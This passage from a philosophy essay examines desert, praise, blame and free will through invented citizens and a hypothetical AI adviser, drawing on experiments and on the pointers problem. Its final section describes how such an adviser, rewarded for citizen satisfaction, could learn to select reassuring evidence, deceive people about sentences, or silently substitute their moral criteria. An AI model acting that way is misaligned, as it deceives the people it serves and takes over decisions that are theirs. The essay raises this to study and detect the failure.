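| Prior | She resists the doubt, or finds another reason why Dana deserves punishment | She wants more punishment and becomes surer that the decision was open | She wants the same punishment and changes her view of what desert requires |

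The middle column distinguishes the prior pattern from the others, and few surveys include anything like it. The adviser could tell Ruth that Dana stole from a dying colleague's pension fund, then ask how sure she is that Dana's decision was open. The new fact has no bearing on whether earlier events settled that decision, so if Ruth's confidence rises, some of it comes from her anger. This would not prove that all of it does, because her wish to punish and her belief that the decision was open can strengthen each other. Ruth could be more confident because she is angry and still be ready to relent if she lost that confidence.

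For the other columns, the adviser should specify that the punishment would benefit nobody, as Shariff and colleagues did. Otherwise Ruth could keep supporting prison as a deterrent, and the adviser would wrongly conclude that her desert claim did not depend on openness. The adviser should also ask about belief and about punishment on separate occasions and avoid hinting at the answer it expects, since the registered report by Genschow, Protzko and Braem shows how easily people's answers can follow a study's apparent purpose. Two people who fit the same row may differ in degree. If Ruth lowers the sentence from five years to three when she supposes that the theft was inevitable, about two of the five years depend on openness.

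Ruth's wish to punish may also differ from her considered claim about what Dana deserves. Suppose she comes to accept determinism and says, "I still want her in prison, but I can no longer say that she deserves it". An experimenter who recorded only the prison sentence she wanted would class her as independent. But she has withdrawn the desert claim, as her condition requires, and no longer thinks her remaining desire to punish is justified. The adviser should therefore ask Ruth what she would want to happen to Dana and whether she would stand by that wish as a reason to punish.

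## Credit, praise and unequal reward

The adviser can't reliably work out what Ruth thinks Eli deserves by taking her view of what Dana deserves and replacing "punishment" with "reward", because people judge good and bad acts by different rules. Guglielmo and Malle (2019) found in *Asymmetric morality* that people's blame depends heavily on whether someone merely thought about an act, wanted to do it or intended to do it, while their praise depends less on these distinctions. People also praise things they would never blame, such as buildings, works of art and loyal pets (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Praise and Blame*).

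These are facts about how people judge. Some philosophers also think that praise and blame have different desert conditions.

### Praise without the ability to do otherwise

*Asymmetrical freedom* (Wolf, 1980) gives the best-known argument for a difference. Wolf holds that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. If Eli reported the fraud because he saw that it was harming other people, he used that ability, so he is responsible even if he couldn't have kept quiet. Dana didn't use the ability and may not have had it. If her history made it impossible for her to resist the money, she lacked the ability and doesn't deserve blame.

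Ordinary speech fits this view. "He couldn't tell a lie" is a compliment, but "she couldn't stop herself" is an excuse.

If earlier events determined both decisions, so that neither person could have done otherwise, Wolf's argument implies that Eli deserves praise but Dana does not deserve blame. A citizen who accepted this argument would agree with Omar about Eli and with Ruth about Dana.

Someone who tests abilities by varying the circumstances, as some compatibilists do, can reply that Eli could have done otherwise. If the police had asked him to stay silent for a week while they collected evidence, he would have agreed. So he was able to keep quiet and simply had no good reason to. By the same test, Dana was able to leave the money alone if she would have done so when an audit was due. Praise and blame would then both require the ability to do otherwise, and both people would have it.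 This reply doesn't work for anyone who, like Ruth, wants to know what Eli could have done given exactly the same past and laws of nature.

Wolf also holds that blame requires the ability to do otherwise, but Harry Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black suggests that blame, like praise, does not.

Ruth could also object that Wolf ignores where Eli's honesty came from. If neuroscientists had programmed him at birth so that he was certain to expose Dana for the right reasons, he would still deserve full credit on Wolf's argument. Ruth would say the credit belongs to the neuroscientists, just as she would blame them if they had programmed him to steal.

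### Talents and character that nobody earned

Eli's parents, rather than neuroscientists, shaped him. Suppose they praised him for owning up to things, stood by him when he got into trouble for it, and later gave him enough money that he could afford to lose his job. He did nothing to earn any of this.

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves their natural talents, any more than they deserve to be born into a rich family. According to *Is Desert in the Details?* (2010), by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, Rawls considered this one of the fixed points of our moral judgments, and several later philosophers have treated it as nearly beyond dispute. He applied the same reasoning to the character that makes people work hard, because it depends largely on a fortunate family and social position. Eli's courage is a trait of this kind.

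The conclusion that Eli deserves nothing for using his courage needs a further premise, that a person can deserve something only if he also deserves whatever he used to get it. Robert Nozick rejected this premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saying that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". If they had to be, nobody could deserve anything, since everyone's achievements depend on things like being born healthy. Nozick also thought that people can be entitled to their talents without deserving them. Nobody deserves two working kidneys, for example, but that doesn't give anyone else a claim to one.

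The disputed premise closely resembles a step in Galen Strawson's regress argument, that people can be responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for how they are. This is the step most of his critics reject, and someone who rejects it will probably side with Nozick here. In a further answer, David Schmidtz argues that people can come to deserve good fortune by what they do with it afterwards. On this view, Eli may now deserve his upbringing, even though he did not when he received it.

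Rawls thought that pay and punishment have different purposes. In his view, unequal pay covers the costs of training and attracts people to jobs where others need them, whereas the criminal law enforces duties that people already have, and in a just society those who break it show a bad character. This is a reason to have two kinds of institution, but it doesn't explain why luck in a person's upbringing should cancel credit and not blame, since Dana didn't choose her early influences either.

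Ines accepts that luck cancels both, but she can still praise people. Derk Pereboom keeps praise as a way to encourage good conduct, and he also keeps part of gratitude. Gratitude may partly involve thinking that someone deserves credit, but a parent can be thankful for a small child's kindness, and take joy in it, without thinking that the child is morally responsible. Ines can be thankful to Eli in the same way.

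### Talent in general and in particular

Freiman and Nichols tested whether ordinary people share Rawls's view of talent, using questions that Giberson reproduces in *Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete*. They asked some people to suppose that certain individuals earn more than others solely because of genetic advantages, and to say whether this was fair. They told other people about Amy and Beth, two jazz singers who practise equally hard. Beth has a better voice because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. People who got the general question said the higher earnings were not fair, but those who read about the singers said it was fair for Beth to earn more than Amy.

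The contrast resembles one that Nichols and Joshua Knobe found in judgments of wrongdoing. They attributed theirs to horror at a particular murder, but a jazz singer doesn't provoke horror, so if the two contrasts have the same cause, it is probably something else. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal of two mental systems would explain both.

However, the two questions about talent differ in more than how concrete they are. Beth practises hard and sings well, while the people in the general question have only their genes. Giberson suggests that readers of the story compare Beth's pay with her performances and no longer think about where her voice came from. He predicts that far fewer of them would call her earnings fair if the question reminded them of her genetic advantage. If he is right, people think that someone can deserve a reward for performing well but not for having certain genes,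 which is close to Nozick's position. Some people may instead have called Beth's earnings fair only because her audiences chose to pay her, which would entitle her to the money whether or not she deserves it.

### Effort under unequal incentives

Circumstances affect how hard people try, so effort may not be a safer basis for credit than talent. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested whether people allow for the effect of circumstances. He hired workers to find email addresses online and set each worker's pay by lottery at either 50 cents or 10 cents per address. He then asked 653 Americans to divide the combined earnings of a high-paid and a low-paid worker as they thought the two deserved.

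About half of these observers judged workers who had learned their rate only after they finished. Since both workers had faced the same odds, the one who did more had been more willing to work. The other observers judged workers who had known their rate from the start. Those with the high rate found 16.8 addresses on average, compared with 5.0 for those with the low rate. An observer who wanted to correct for the discouraging effect of a low rate should therefore have given the low-paid worker a larger share in the second case than in the first, for the same amount of work.

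Observers did not compensate the low-paid worker for the effect of his low rate on how much work he did. They gave him 44.1% of the money when the workers had not known their rates and 43.6% when the workers had known them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 1.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.8, so any correction was tiny. Observers did compensate him for being paid less for the same work, since he would have received 31.9% without redistribution.

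The observers expected workers to do more at the high rate. Their average guess was 3.46 times as much, and the true figure was 3.33. Another 274 observers read about this effect just before dividing the money, and gave the low-paid worker 43.5% of it.

Knowing how the particular worker would have behaved did make a difference. In a further experiment with 945 people, Andre told some observers that the low-paid worker would have matched the other worker's output at the high rate. These observers gave him 9.7 percentage points more than those told that he would have done no more work at that rate. Observers given no information treated him much as if the higher rate would not have changed his output.

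Even with this information, people disagreed. Andre estimates that 40% of people reward only the work a person actually did, 28% reward the work that person would have done in equal circumstances, 16% leave the money as it is and 15% always divide it equally.

Andre also asked about invented cases closer to Eli's. In one, a man from a rich family learned that hard work pays, worked hard and earns $125,000 a year. Another man grew up poor, heard that the poor stay poor, never worked hard and earns $25,000, or 17% of their combined income. On average, people thought the poorer man should have 24% of it. Telling them that he would have worked hard if he had grown up in the rich family raised that share by only four percentage points. In a separate survey, 73% called the two men's unequal circumstances unfair, but 82% called the resulting difference in income fair.

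### Choices that make no difference

People may give credit for even a very minor choice. *Choice and personal responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on how much of a choice is enough. In the largest, 5,757 Norwegians each decided whether to redistribute $8 between two workers, one of whom had won it in a lottery while the other got nothing. In one version, the workers made no choice. In another, each worker picked the colour of the winning ball, with an equal chance of success either way. In a third, they could enter the lottery or take 25 cents, which hardly anyone would prefer.

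| What the workers chose | Observers who divided the money equally | Observers who gave the loser nothing | Observers who said the workers had no control over their earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 5% | 82% |
| The colour of the ball | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| The lottery over 25 cents | 58% | 17% | 58% |

Letting workers pick a colour did not make observers more likely to think the workers had control, but it made fewer observers willing to share the money equally. The effect was about as large among observers who said the workers had no control at all, so an illusion that the winner had somehow guessed well does not explain it. Hasty answers do not explain it either, since people who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers showed the effect at least as strongly.

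Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a choice makes people hold others responsible for the outcome. But a majority of observers divided the money equally in all three versions, so the empty choice made no difference to most of them. Those who left the winner with more may have felt that the workers had accepted the terms of a bet by picking a colour, rather than that the winner deserved the extra money.

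### Merit and luck across countries

Andre's observers were all American, and those of Cappelen and colleagues were Norwegian. A much larger study, *Fairness Across the World* (2026), by Ingvild Almås, Cappelen, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden, covered more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, participants decided whether to redistribute real money between other people.

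People across the world cared more about whether an inequality came from luck or merit than about how much it would cost to reduce it. Countries disagreed mainly about luck. The merit view, that performance justifies unequal pay but luck does not, was most common in the West. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing money gained by chance. Within countries, richer people are more likely than poorer ones to hold the merit view, according to *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier summary of the team's research.

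A person who leaves a lottery winner's money alone may think that the winner deserves it, that it belongs to the winner whether or not it is deserved, or that outsiders have no right to take it. An adviser therefore should not conclude that most people in China think lottery winners deserve their winnings. The merit view is ambiguous too, because a worker can perform better through effort or talent.

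### Whether credit requires ultimate control

Most of Andre's observers were not reluctant to reward effort that a lottery had encouraged, which suggests that people don't give credit only to those who are the ultimate source of what they do. Even the 28% who corrected for unequal pay did not require ultimate control. They rewarded a worker for how hard he would have worked at the higher rate, which depends on a willingness to work that he may owe to his genes or his parents. *Intuition about Justice* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It compares desert with luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck instead of choice. People's intuitions favoured desert in three kinds of case where the two views conflict.

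These results are evidence against the idea that most people share Rawls's doubts about effort. They are much weaker evidence against Ruth's view that a worker deserves nothing if his effort was inevitable. None of the experiments varied whether the workers' choices were open. A rate of 10 cents discourages work without making it impossible, and no observer read that earlier events had settled what the workers would do. Ruth could therefore reward the harder worker in every one of these experiments and still hold her view.

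The adviser therefore has to ask about this separately. It could adapt its earlier question about Dana and ask whether Eli, if his actions were causally determined, would deserve to fare even slightly better for his report when rewarding him would encourage nobody and take nothing from anyone.

### What the citizens would say about Eli

Eli's colleague Noor noticed the same missing money and said nothing. She supports three relatives, and a previous employer sacked her for making a complaint. The firm has $5,000 for a reward.

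Ruth would give Eli the reward if, until he decided, there was a real chance that he would keep quiet. His upbringing could have made honesty likely without making it certain, so she need not withdraw the reward when she learns about his parents. If they had made silence impossible for him, she would look for earlier open choices by which he helped form his own character. If there were none, she would have to say he does not deserve the money, unless Wolf's argument persuades her that praise requires less freedom than blame does.

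Omar would say that Eli deserves the reward either way, because Eli understood why the fraud was wrong and acted on that understanding. Having good parents is one way to acquire this ability, and Omar does not think that acquiring it by luck makes it any less Eli's own. He would excuse Noor's silence, or blame her very little, because of the pressure she was under. But he could consistently give her no reward, because having an excuse does not earn one.

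Ines thinks Eli does not deserve the $5,000 in the basic sense. She would thank him and make up any pay he lost by coming forward. She would support a further payment if it made others more likely to report fraud. However, Eli was able to take the risk and Noor was not, so the money might do more good if the firm used it to protect the jobs of people who report wrongdoing.

Andre's results suggest that the adviser should ask Ruth and Omar whether Noor should share the reward if she would certainly have reported the fraud in Eli's position. Some people who would at first give her nothing might change their minds if they were told that she would have. In another of Andre's experiments, people were more inclined to consider what a worker would have done when they were handing out an extra $20 than when they were redistributing earnings. Eli's reward would also be extra money. Nobody will know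 for certain what Noor would have done, so the adviser should find out whether a citizen is ignoring her circumstances on principle or only because of that uncertainty.

### The cost of a mistaken reward

Suppose the adviser recommends $5,000 for Eli and a year in prison for Dana, and Ines is right that neither deserves anything. The firm has paid Eli $5,000 it did not owe him, and he is better off. Dana has lost a year of her life, which served no purpose unless the sentence did some other good.

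This difference would matter even if Wolf were wrong and people had to meet the same condition to deserve praise as to deserve blame. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that we need stronger reasons to believe the condition is met when we treat someone as blameworthy than when we treat someone as praiseworthy. So doubts that should stop the adviser from recommending prison need not stop it from recommending a bonus, though how strong the reasons must be before the state may punish is a separate question.

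Blame and praise differ in a similar way even when they are only verbal. *Which Matters More* (2025) notes that a wrongful accusation can cause resentment and psychological harm in the person accused, and that the accuser can lose friends or face retaliation. False praise seems to do almost no harm to the person who gives it or the person who receives it.

An undeserved reward may still harm other people. If the firm has only one promotion to offer and gives it to Eli when he does not deserve it, Noor loses her chance for no good reason. In Andre's main experiment, every cent that an observer awarded to one worker came from the other. When people compete for a reward in this way, the adviser needs better grounds for saying that Eli deserves it than it would need for a letter of thanks. Even then, the firm can usually correct the mistake later by promoting Noor as well, but nobody can give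 Dana back a year in prison.

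## What becomes of a desert claim if its supposed basis does not exist

Suppose no human choice is open in the way Ruth requires, perhaps because determinism is true, or because chance affects people's decisions without anyone settling how they turn out. Ruth's condition for saying that Dana deserves prison would then fail, but the adviser still would not know what Ruth wanted done with Dana. Ruth might withdraw the claim, find another reason for it, or keep only part of it.

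Like free will, other things people value may turn out not to exist. Researchers who study how an AI could learn human values have described this general problem, because such an AI may have a more accurate picture of the world than the people it helps.

### Values that depend on unobserved things

In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that people's values are functions of latent variables in their models of the world. People care about things they infer from the patterns of light that reach their eyes, such as whether other people are happy, rather than about the patterns themselves. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a good life. She wants this to be true, not just to believe it, even though she may never find out.

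Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but hardly any of the pictures show it, so people rank that world about as highly as a peaceful one. The AI might conclude that people mainly want not to hear about mass killings. To avoid this mistake, it has to aim at what people actually value, not at their impression of it. Wentworth then asks what the AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, if ghosts don't exist. He calls this the pointers problem because latent variables seem to point to real things, and it is hard to find out what they point to, if anything.

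Ruth's view of a sentence *s* for Dana can be written as a function of this kind:

V(s) = K × O × D(s) + G(s)

K is 1 if Dana knew she was doing wrong and nobody forced her, and 0 otherwise. O is 1 if the theft came from an undetermined choice that Dana herself settled, at the time or earlier, and 0 otherwise. D(s) is how much Ruth values Dana receiving sentence s if Dana deserves it. G(s) covers everything else Ruth cares about, including the safety of other firms and the harm to Dana. Omar's function has no O, and Ines's is just G(s).

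A court can investigate K, but it cannot observe O directly, so Ruth has to judge the sentence by how likely she thinks it is that O is 1. Anything that makes her more confident that O is 1 makes prison look better to her. But if O is actually 0, her confidence does not make prison any better.

If O is 0, the function still gives an answer. The first term disappears and G(s) remains, so a long sentence that protects nobody only harms Dana. One complication is that an accurate theory of the brain might contain nothing that corresponds to O. It might describe thousands of small neural events, each partly random, with no fact about whether Dana "settled" anything. O would then be neither 1 nor 0. Wentworth thinks a helper in this position has no good option, because the person's own model may give false predictions and her values may be undefined in any other model.

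The other complication is that the formula may misdescribe Ruth, because it implies that she would calmly let the first term disappear.

### The ghost example from both sides

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski notes that the absence of ghosts seems at first to cause no trouble, since nobody has to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. He then asks the reader to imagine a society in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. People there explain in terms of ghosts why they should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, and then one of them learns that there are no ghosts.

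An AI could still help her if it understood her well enough to predict what she would value after the news. Demski therefore adds that she does not trust her own reaction. She knows that she would eventually find something to believe, but she doubts that it would be good. He describes three ways she might respond:

- She gives up the explanations but keeps the values, and goes on thinking that lying and murder are wrong.
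- She gives up every value that she used to explain by ghosts. She still enjoys beauty and physical pleasure, but no longer cares much about truth or family.
- She keeps some of these values and gives up others, perhaps by asking what she would have come to value if she had never believed in ghosts.

Demski concludes that she needs philosophical help to decide, and that the AI should not treat her first reaction as her true values. Ruth's position is less desperate, since she can explain honesty without mentioning open choices. But she may also rely on open choices when she feels proud of giving up smoking or grateful to a friend who stood by her. If so, she has reason to distrust what she says about Dana in the first hour after the news.

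Demski also distinguishes the helper's standpoint from that of the person it helps. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as if it were one hidden condition. Suppose humans could only think of it as one condition and wanted to get rid of it, while an AI understood the separate problems but had no single variable for depression. From the AI's standpoint, it would be a mistake to aim at convincing people that depression was cured, or to adopt the cruder human model, which would make its treatment less effective. Translating the human goal into the AI's terms seems better, but there may be no good translation. In that case, Demski would want the AI to recognise this instead of using the best of the bad ones.

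A person being helped by an AI has to believe that its estimates track the truth about what she cares about, but the AI doesn't have to share her model or agree with her own estimates. Similarly, a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed he is better than he can himself. Demski proposes that an AI should use models that people would regard, by their own standards, as better at tracking what they value.

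Ruth would probably trust the adviser's judgment on whether a blackmailer's email is genuine, but she may not accept any physicist or neuroscientist as an authority on whether Dana settled her own decision. The adviser should find out what Ruth would accept as evidence about O before it tells her that O is 0. If she would accept none, she and the adviser disagree about more than the facts of the case.

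### Three ways to treat Ruth's claim

The adviser could drop the claim that Dana deserves prison. Eliminativism about free will is the view that free will does not exist and that people should stop reasoning as if it did. *Free Will Eliminativism* (Caruso 2015) defends this view. Dropping the claim leaves only G(s), and Ruth would support whatever protects people with the least harm to Dana, much as Ines does. Similarly, a court that has condemned a woman for witchcraft and then learns that there are no witches should release her rather than look for another reason why she deserves to be burned.

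The adviser could instead keep the claim and give it a new basis. Preservationists hold that free will exists, though it may differ from what people thought it was. Ruth could adopt Omar's condition, which would remove O from her function and leave the desert term in place. She could also follow Manuel Vargas, whose revisionism is a form of preservationism. Vargas accepts that ordinary beliefs about free will are partly wrong, but he wants to correct them and keep holding people responsible because of the good this does.

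These two new bases lead to different claims. If Ruth adopts Omar's condition, she still thinks that Dana should fare worse even when this benefits nobody. If she adopts Vargas's two-level justification, her claim is no longer about basic desert. She might say "Dana deserves prison" in either case, so the adviser should record which claim she means.

The adviser could also split the claim. When Ruth says that Dana deserves prison, she may want to keep other firms safe, to have a court publicly recognise that Dana wronged her employer, and to make Dana suffer for it. Only the case for making her suffer depends on O. A court can truly declare that Dana stole, that she knew it was wrong and that her employer did not deserve such treatment, even if the theft was inevitable. The practice Derk Pereboom defends, of demanding answers from wrongdoers, allows such a declaration.

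Dropping the claim and splitting it may lead to the same sanction. But after dropping it, the adviser has to rely on whatever else Ruth has said she cares about, and she may never have mentioned recognition separately because she took it to be part of the punishment. Dana might then lose her access to the accounts without anyone stating that she had done wrong. Ruth could reasonably complain that this ignored something she still valued.

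McCormick (2022) writes in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will* that eliminativists are often motivated by the thought that it is wrong to harm people who don't deserve it, while preservationists are often more concerned about victims. She argues that concern for victims should take priority. This counts against dropping Ruth's claim entirely, but it is a weaker reason to keep all of it, because Dana's employer may want her money back and a public finding in her favour without needing Dana to suffer.

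### What "free will" refers to

Eliminativists and preservationists can agree on every fact about how people make decisions and still disagree about whether free will exists. Part of their disagreement is about how words refer to things.

On a descriptive theory of reference, a term refers to whatever fits the most important claims people make with it. If nothing fits them, the term refers to nothing. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things released. When they found no such substance, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist.

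On a causal-historical theory, someone first applies a term to a sample, and later speakers pass it on. The term refers to whatever the sample really is, even if everyone is badly mistaken about it. People once thought that whales were fish. When they learned otherwise, they reclassified whales as mammals rather than concluding that whales did not exist. Hilary Putnam imagined a more extreme case, in which we discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. He thought we should conclude that cats are robots, not that there are no cats.

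McCormick credits Mark Heller with applying this idea to free will in 1996. Heller proposed that we start with clear examples of free action and find out what they have in common, as we would with cats. If ordinary decisions turn out to be determined, then on his view free will is something determined. On the second reading of Roskies and Nichols's results, described earlier, people use "free choice" in this way.

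Shaun Nichols thinks that both theories are right about some uses of the term "free will". When Galen Strawson says that free will doesn't exist, he means that nothing fits the usual description, which may be true. Vargas may also be right that free will isn't what we thought, since he is talking about something that does exist. On McCormick's account of Nichols's view, people's practical interests help determine which way of referring they should use. Nichols relies partly on research about natural kind terms, such as "water" and "tiger". Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that these terms can have either kind of meaning, depending on the conversation.

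The experiments in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) give this view limited support. They tested how people use a biological term instead of asking for their intuitions about what it refers to, and found signs of both descriptive and causal-historical reference. But the paper concludes that some natural kind terms are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some a mixture. So even if "tiger" can be used both ways, "free will" might not be.

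Caruso grants Nichols's view for the sake of argument and tries to show that free will does not exist on either the descriptive or the causal-historical theory of reference. On the descriptive theory, if ordinary beliefs about free will are badly wrong, nothing fits the description, and eliminativism follows directly. On the causal-historical theory, the outcome depends on what people first applied the term to. People cannot point at free will as they can at a whale, so Caruso thinks they probably applied the term to their experience of acting freely.

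Caruso asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as we do but never feel that they are acting freely, much as some patients feel that a hand is moving by itself. Such people would probably never have come up with the idea of free will, although they would have everything that many compatibilists say it consists of. Caruso also considers whether the term "free will" could have got its reference from practices of praise and blame, but objects that these vary too much. Some honour cultures, for example, punish a wrongdoer's relatives, who had no control over what happened. He then argues that we experience our choices as undetermined. If they are not, the experience is an illusion, and the term that people attached to it refers to nothing.

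The last step is doubtful. People can use a misleading experience to pick out something real. The word "sunset" comes from the way the sun seems to sink, but we didn't conclude that there are no sunsets when we learned that the earth turns. Similarly, people may have used the feeling of freedom to pick out whatever they were doing when they had it, which would be real even if the feeling was misleading. Caruso would have to show that they meant to name only a process that was exactly as it felt. Oisín Deery, whose chapter *Preserving preservationism (about free will)* takes up Caruso's challenge, treats free will as a natural kind. According to McCormick, Deery agrees that the experience has libertarian content but thinks it is accurate.

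Todd and Rabern point out in *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism* that chemists had to examine water to learn that it is H2O, whereas incompatibilists defend their view by reasoning about power and alternatives, without examining any human decisions. If Ruth accepts the consequence argument, she probably doesn't use "free choice" to refer to whatever people turn out to do when they decide.

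If Heller is right that "free will" refers to ordinary decisions, then "Dana had free will" is true, but Ruth might still doubt that Dana deserves prison. Suppose someone believes she may not eat meat on Fridays, but eats whale because she thinks it is a fish. When she learns that whales are mammals, she can still call them whales, but she loses her reason for thinking she may eat them on Fridays. Similarly, Ruth can still call Dana's decision free, but find that what she now means by "free" no longer seems to justify making anyone suffer.

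### Changing one's mind if determinism is proved

John Martin Fischer begins his case for compatibilist responsibility by imagining respected scientists announcing that earlier events and the laws of nature fully explain everything that happens. He doesn't think we should then stop treating our friends and families as responsible people. His chapter in Timpe and Speak's *Free Will and Theism* (2016) argues that libertarians make responsibility "hang on a thread" by making it depend on whether the laws of nature give some events a probability of 100% or only 99%, which seems an odd basis for it.

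Peter van Inwagen, one of the best-known defenders of the consequence argument, has a way to avoid this. He is a libertarian, but he wrote in 1983 that science might one day give us compelling reasons to believe in determinism: "Then, and only then, I think, should we become compatibilists". He would then give up the rule that someone who has no power over a fact has no power over its consequences, rather than his belief in free will.

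Fischer calls this flip-flopping and argues that it is unreasonable. A proof of determinism would at most reveal a fault that the rule already has, so if van Inwagen would have a good reason to reject the rule then, he should have that reason now. Daniel Speak offered Fischer a counterexample. A man who had special trouble with the transmission while rebuilding a classic car decides that if the car doesn't run, the transmission is probably to blame. He can still reasonably expect the car to run. Fischer accepts the example but denies that it is comparable. If the car doesn't run, that is evidence of a faulty transmission, but he cannot see how determinism would be evidence against a rule about power.

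For example, suppose Ruth starts with the credences below, which are invented. In the upper left cell, nobody deserves anything. To keep the example simple, assume that people can deserve things in the other three cells.

| | Earlier events determine every choice | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Desert requires open choices | 1% | 81% |
| Desert does not require open choices | 9% | 9% |

Ruth is 82% sure that desert requires open choices. If she learns that determinism is true, only the left column remains. There, it is nine times as likely that desert does not require open choices as that it does, so her credence that it does should fall to 10%. She has not been inconsistent, and she had no reason to become a compatibilist earlier.

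But this works only because the upper left cell is so small. If Ruth had thought determinism and the requirement were unrelated, the cell would have contained about 8%, and she would still be 82% sure of the requirement after the announcement. The cell is small because she is already convinced, on other grounds, that people deserve things. Fischer anticipates a similar reply and says it suggests excessive confidence in our freedom and responsibility.

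Steward (2025), in *Strawsonian Optimism for Libertarians*, defends the switch. She holds that agency, the power to act at all, requires an open future, and she is therefore very confident that determinism is false. But she is even surer that there are agents, so if scientists proved determinism, she would conclude that agency does not require an open future after all. She points out that "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did" is obviously true, while "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have" may well be false. Similarly, Ruth can believe both that people would deserve nothing if determinism were true and that, if it turns out to be true, they deserve things anyway.

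David Lewis thought compatibilism follows more directly. We know that we are free, he argued, and for all we know everything is predetermined, so it must be possible to be both. Todd and Rabern reply that "for all we know" can mean either that we are not certain otherwise or that even perfect reasoning from our evidence could not rule it out. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, but he should admit that he might have made a mistake. That admission doesn't make it possible for the theorem to be false. Similarly, Ruth can admit that she might be both free and determined without giving up her view that nobody could be.

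These replies show that van Inwagen's position is consistent. Whether Ruth would be right to switch depends on why she is so sure that people deserve things. Steward is confident about agency, and it is hard to deny that Dana did something when she forged an invoice. But Steward points out that someone could accept that determined people are agents and still think that moral responsibility requires more than agency. Ruth's conviction that Dana deserves to suffer, especially if it comes partly from anger, is less secure than her conviction that Dana acted.

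Van Inwagen imagines finding out that Martians put a device in Himmler's brain at birth that caused all his decisions. He says we would then hardly want to say that Himmler had free will, and that the same would apply to everyone if everyone had such a device. Fischer takes this to show that empirical discoveries could defeat even van Inwagen's belief in responsibility. The example also makes van Inwagen's switch to compatibilism harder to defend, because as a compatibilist he would have to answer Pereboom's four-case argument, and so would Ruth.

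Fischer's argument about physics relies on the fact that Omar's condition could survive any discovery about determinism. That is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the condition is correct. A condition that required only that Dana be alive would be even more secure. The argument has force for people who find, on reflection, that the difference between 99% and 100% doesn't matter to them. The adviser can ask Ruth whether she is one of them.

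### What would favour each treatment

The adviser should ask Ruth why she thinks Dana deserves prison before it mentions any theory of free will. It can then ask her to suppose that the theft was inevitable and say what she would miss if Dana received a milder sanction. The table gives answers that would favour each treatment.

| Question | Drop the claim | Keep it on a new basis | Split it |
|---|---|---|---|
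| Why does Dana deserve prison? | She could really have decided not to steal | She thought it over and did it anyway | Everyone should know that she wronged her employer |
| If the theft was inevitable, should she suffer for it even if this helps nobody? | No | Yes, on Omar's condition; no, on Vargas's justification | No |
| Would repayment, a ban from handling money and a public finding of guilt be enough? | Yes, but the finding matters only if it is useful | No, because she would not get what she deserves | Yes, and the finding matters for its own sake |

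One set of answers is unlikely to settle the question. If Ruth says that Dana should still suffer, the adviser should describe the Martian device and ask again. If she then says that a programmed Dana would deserve nothing, but cannot explain why natural causes are different, that is evidence that openness still matters to her and that she has not really accepted a new basis. If she says that a programmed Dana would also deserve prison, she has accepted one of the least comfortable consequences of Omar's view, and the adviser has better reason to keep the claim.

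A choice between two outcomes could show how much recognition matters to Ruth. In the first, a court announces that Dana stole, and Dana repays the money but doesn't go to prison. In the second, Dana spends a year in prison because of a clerical error unrelated to the theft, and nobody learns that she stole. If Ruth wanted only Dana's suffering, she would prefer the second outcome. If she prefers the first, recognition matters more to her than suffering. She might reject both because she thinks punishment has to be a response to the crime, and then the adviser can't separate recognition from suffering as easily.

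How Ruth treats her past judgments is further evidence of whether she drops the claim or keeps it. Someone who drops it would regard earlier punishments as mistakes, and might think the state owed an apology to people it had imprisoned only because they were thought to deserve it. Someone who keeps it would think those people deserved their sentences all along, and that everyone had misunderstood why.

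Following Demski's point about the ghosts, the adviser should also ask Ruth which of her reactions she would trust. She might want to wait a month, talk to Omar and Ines, or hear from Dana's employer. She might say that answers she gives while angry should not count. If her answers still conflict after that, the adviser should keep more than one treatment open. The method that combines the citizens' claims then determines how much weight each treatment has in the recommendation.

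### Two errors and their signs

The first error is to make Ruth believe that justice was done instead of giving her what she values. Suppose the adviser thinks Dana's decision was probably not open, but finds an expert who will tell Ruth that it was. Ruth becomes more confident that the decision was open, and she is content when Dana goes to prison. By Ruth's own standard, though, Dana has suffered for nothing. The adviser could make the opposite mistake by recommending a sentence that sounds severe and arranging for Dana to serve none of it. Ruth would then believe that Dana had got what she deserved, whether or not Dana deserved anything.

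An adviser could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If its designers rewarded it whenever citizens said they were satisfied with a sentence, it could learn to choose whatever evidence reassured them, just as Wentworth's AI learned to keep genocide out of the pictures. One sign is that the adviser looks harder for evidence that will raise Ruth's confidence than for evidence that might lower it. Another is that its plan depends on her not knowing how it works. An auditor could test for this by explaining the whole plan to Ruth and asking whether she still approves. An adviser that arranges a public finding of guilt would pass, because the finding is true and Ruth wants people to know it.

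The second error is to choose a treatment without telling Ruth. An adviser that silently keeps the claim might replace Ruth's condition with Omar's and record two votes for prison. Dana would then go to prison partly because of the vote of someone who, if asked, might have said Dana deserved nothing. An adviser that silently drops the claim would ignore Ruth's vote, even though she might have had another reason for it that she was willing to defend. In both cases the adviser makes a moral decision that was Ruth's to make and presents it as interpretation.

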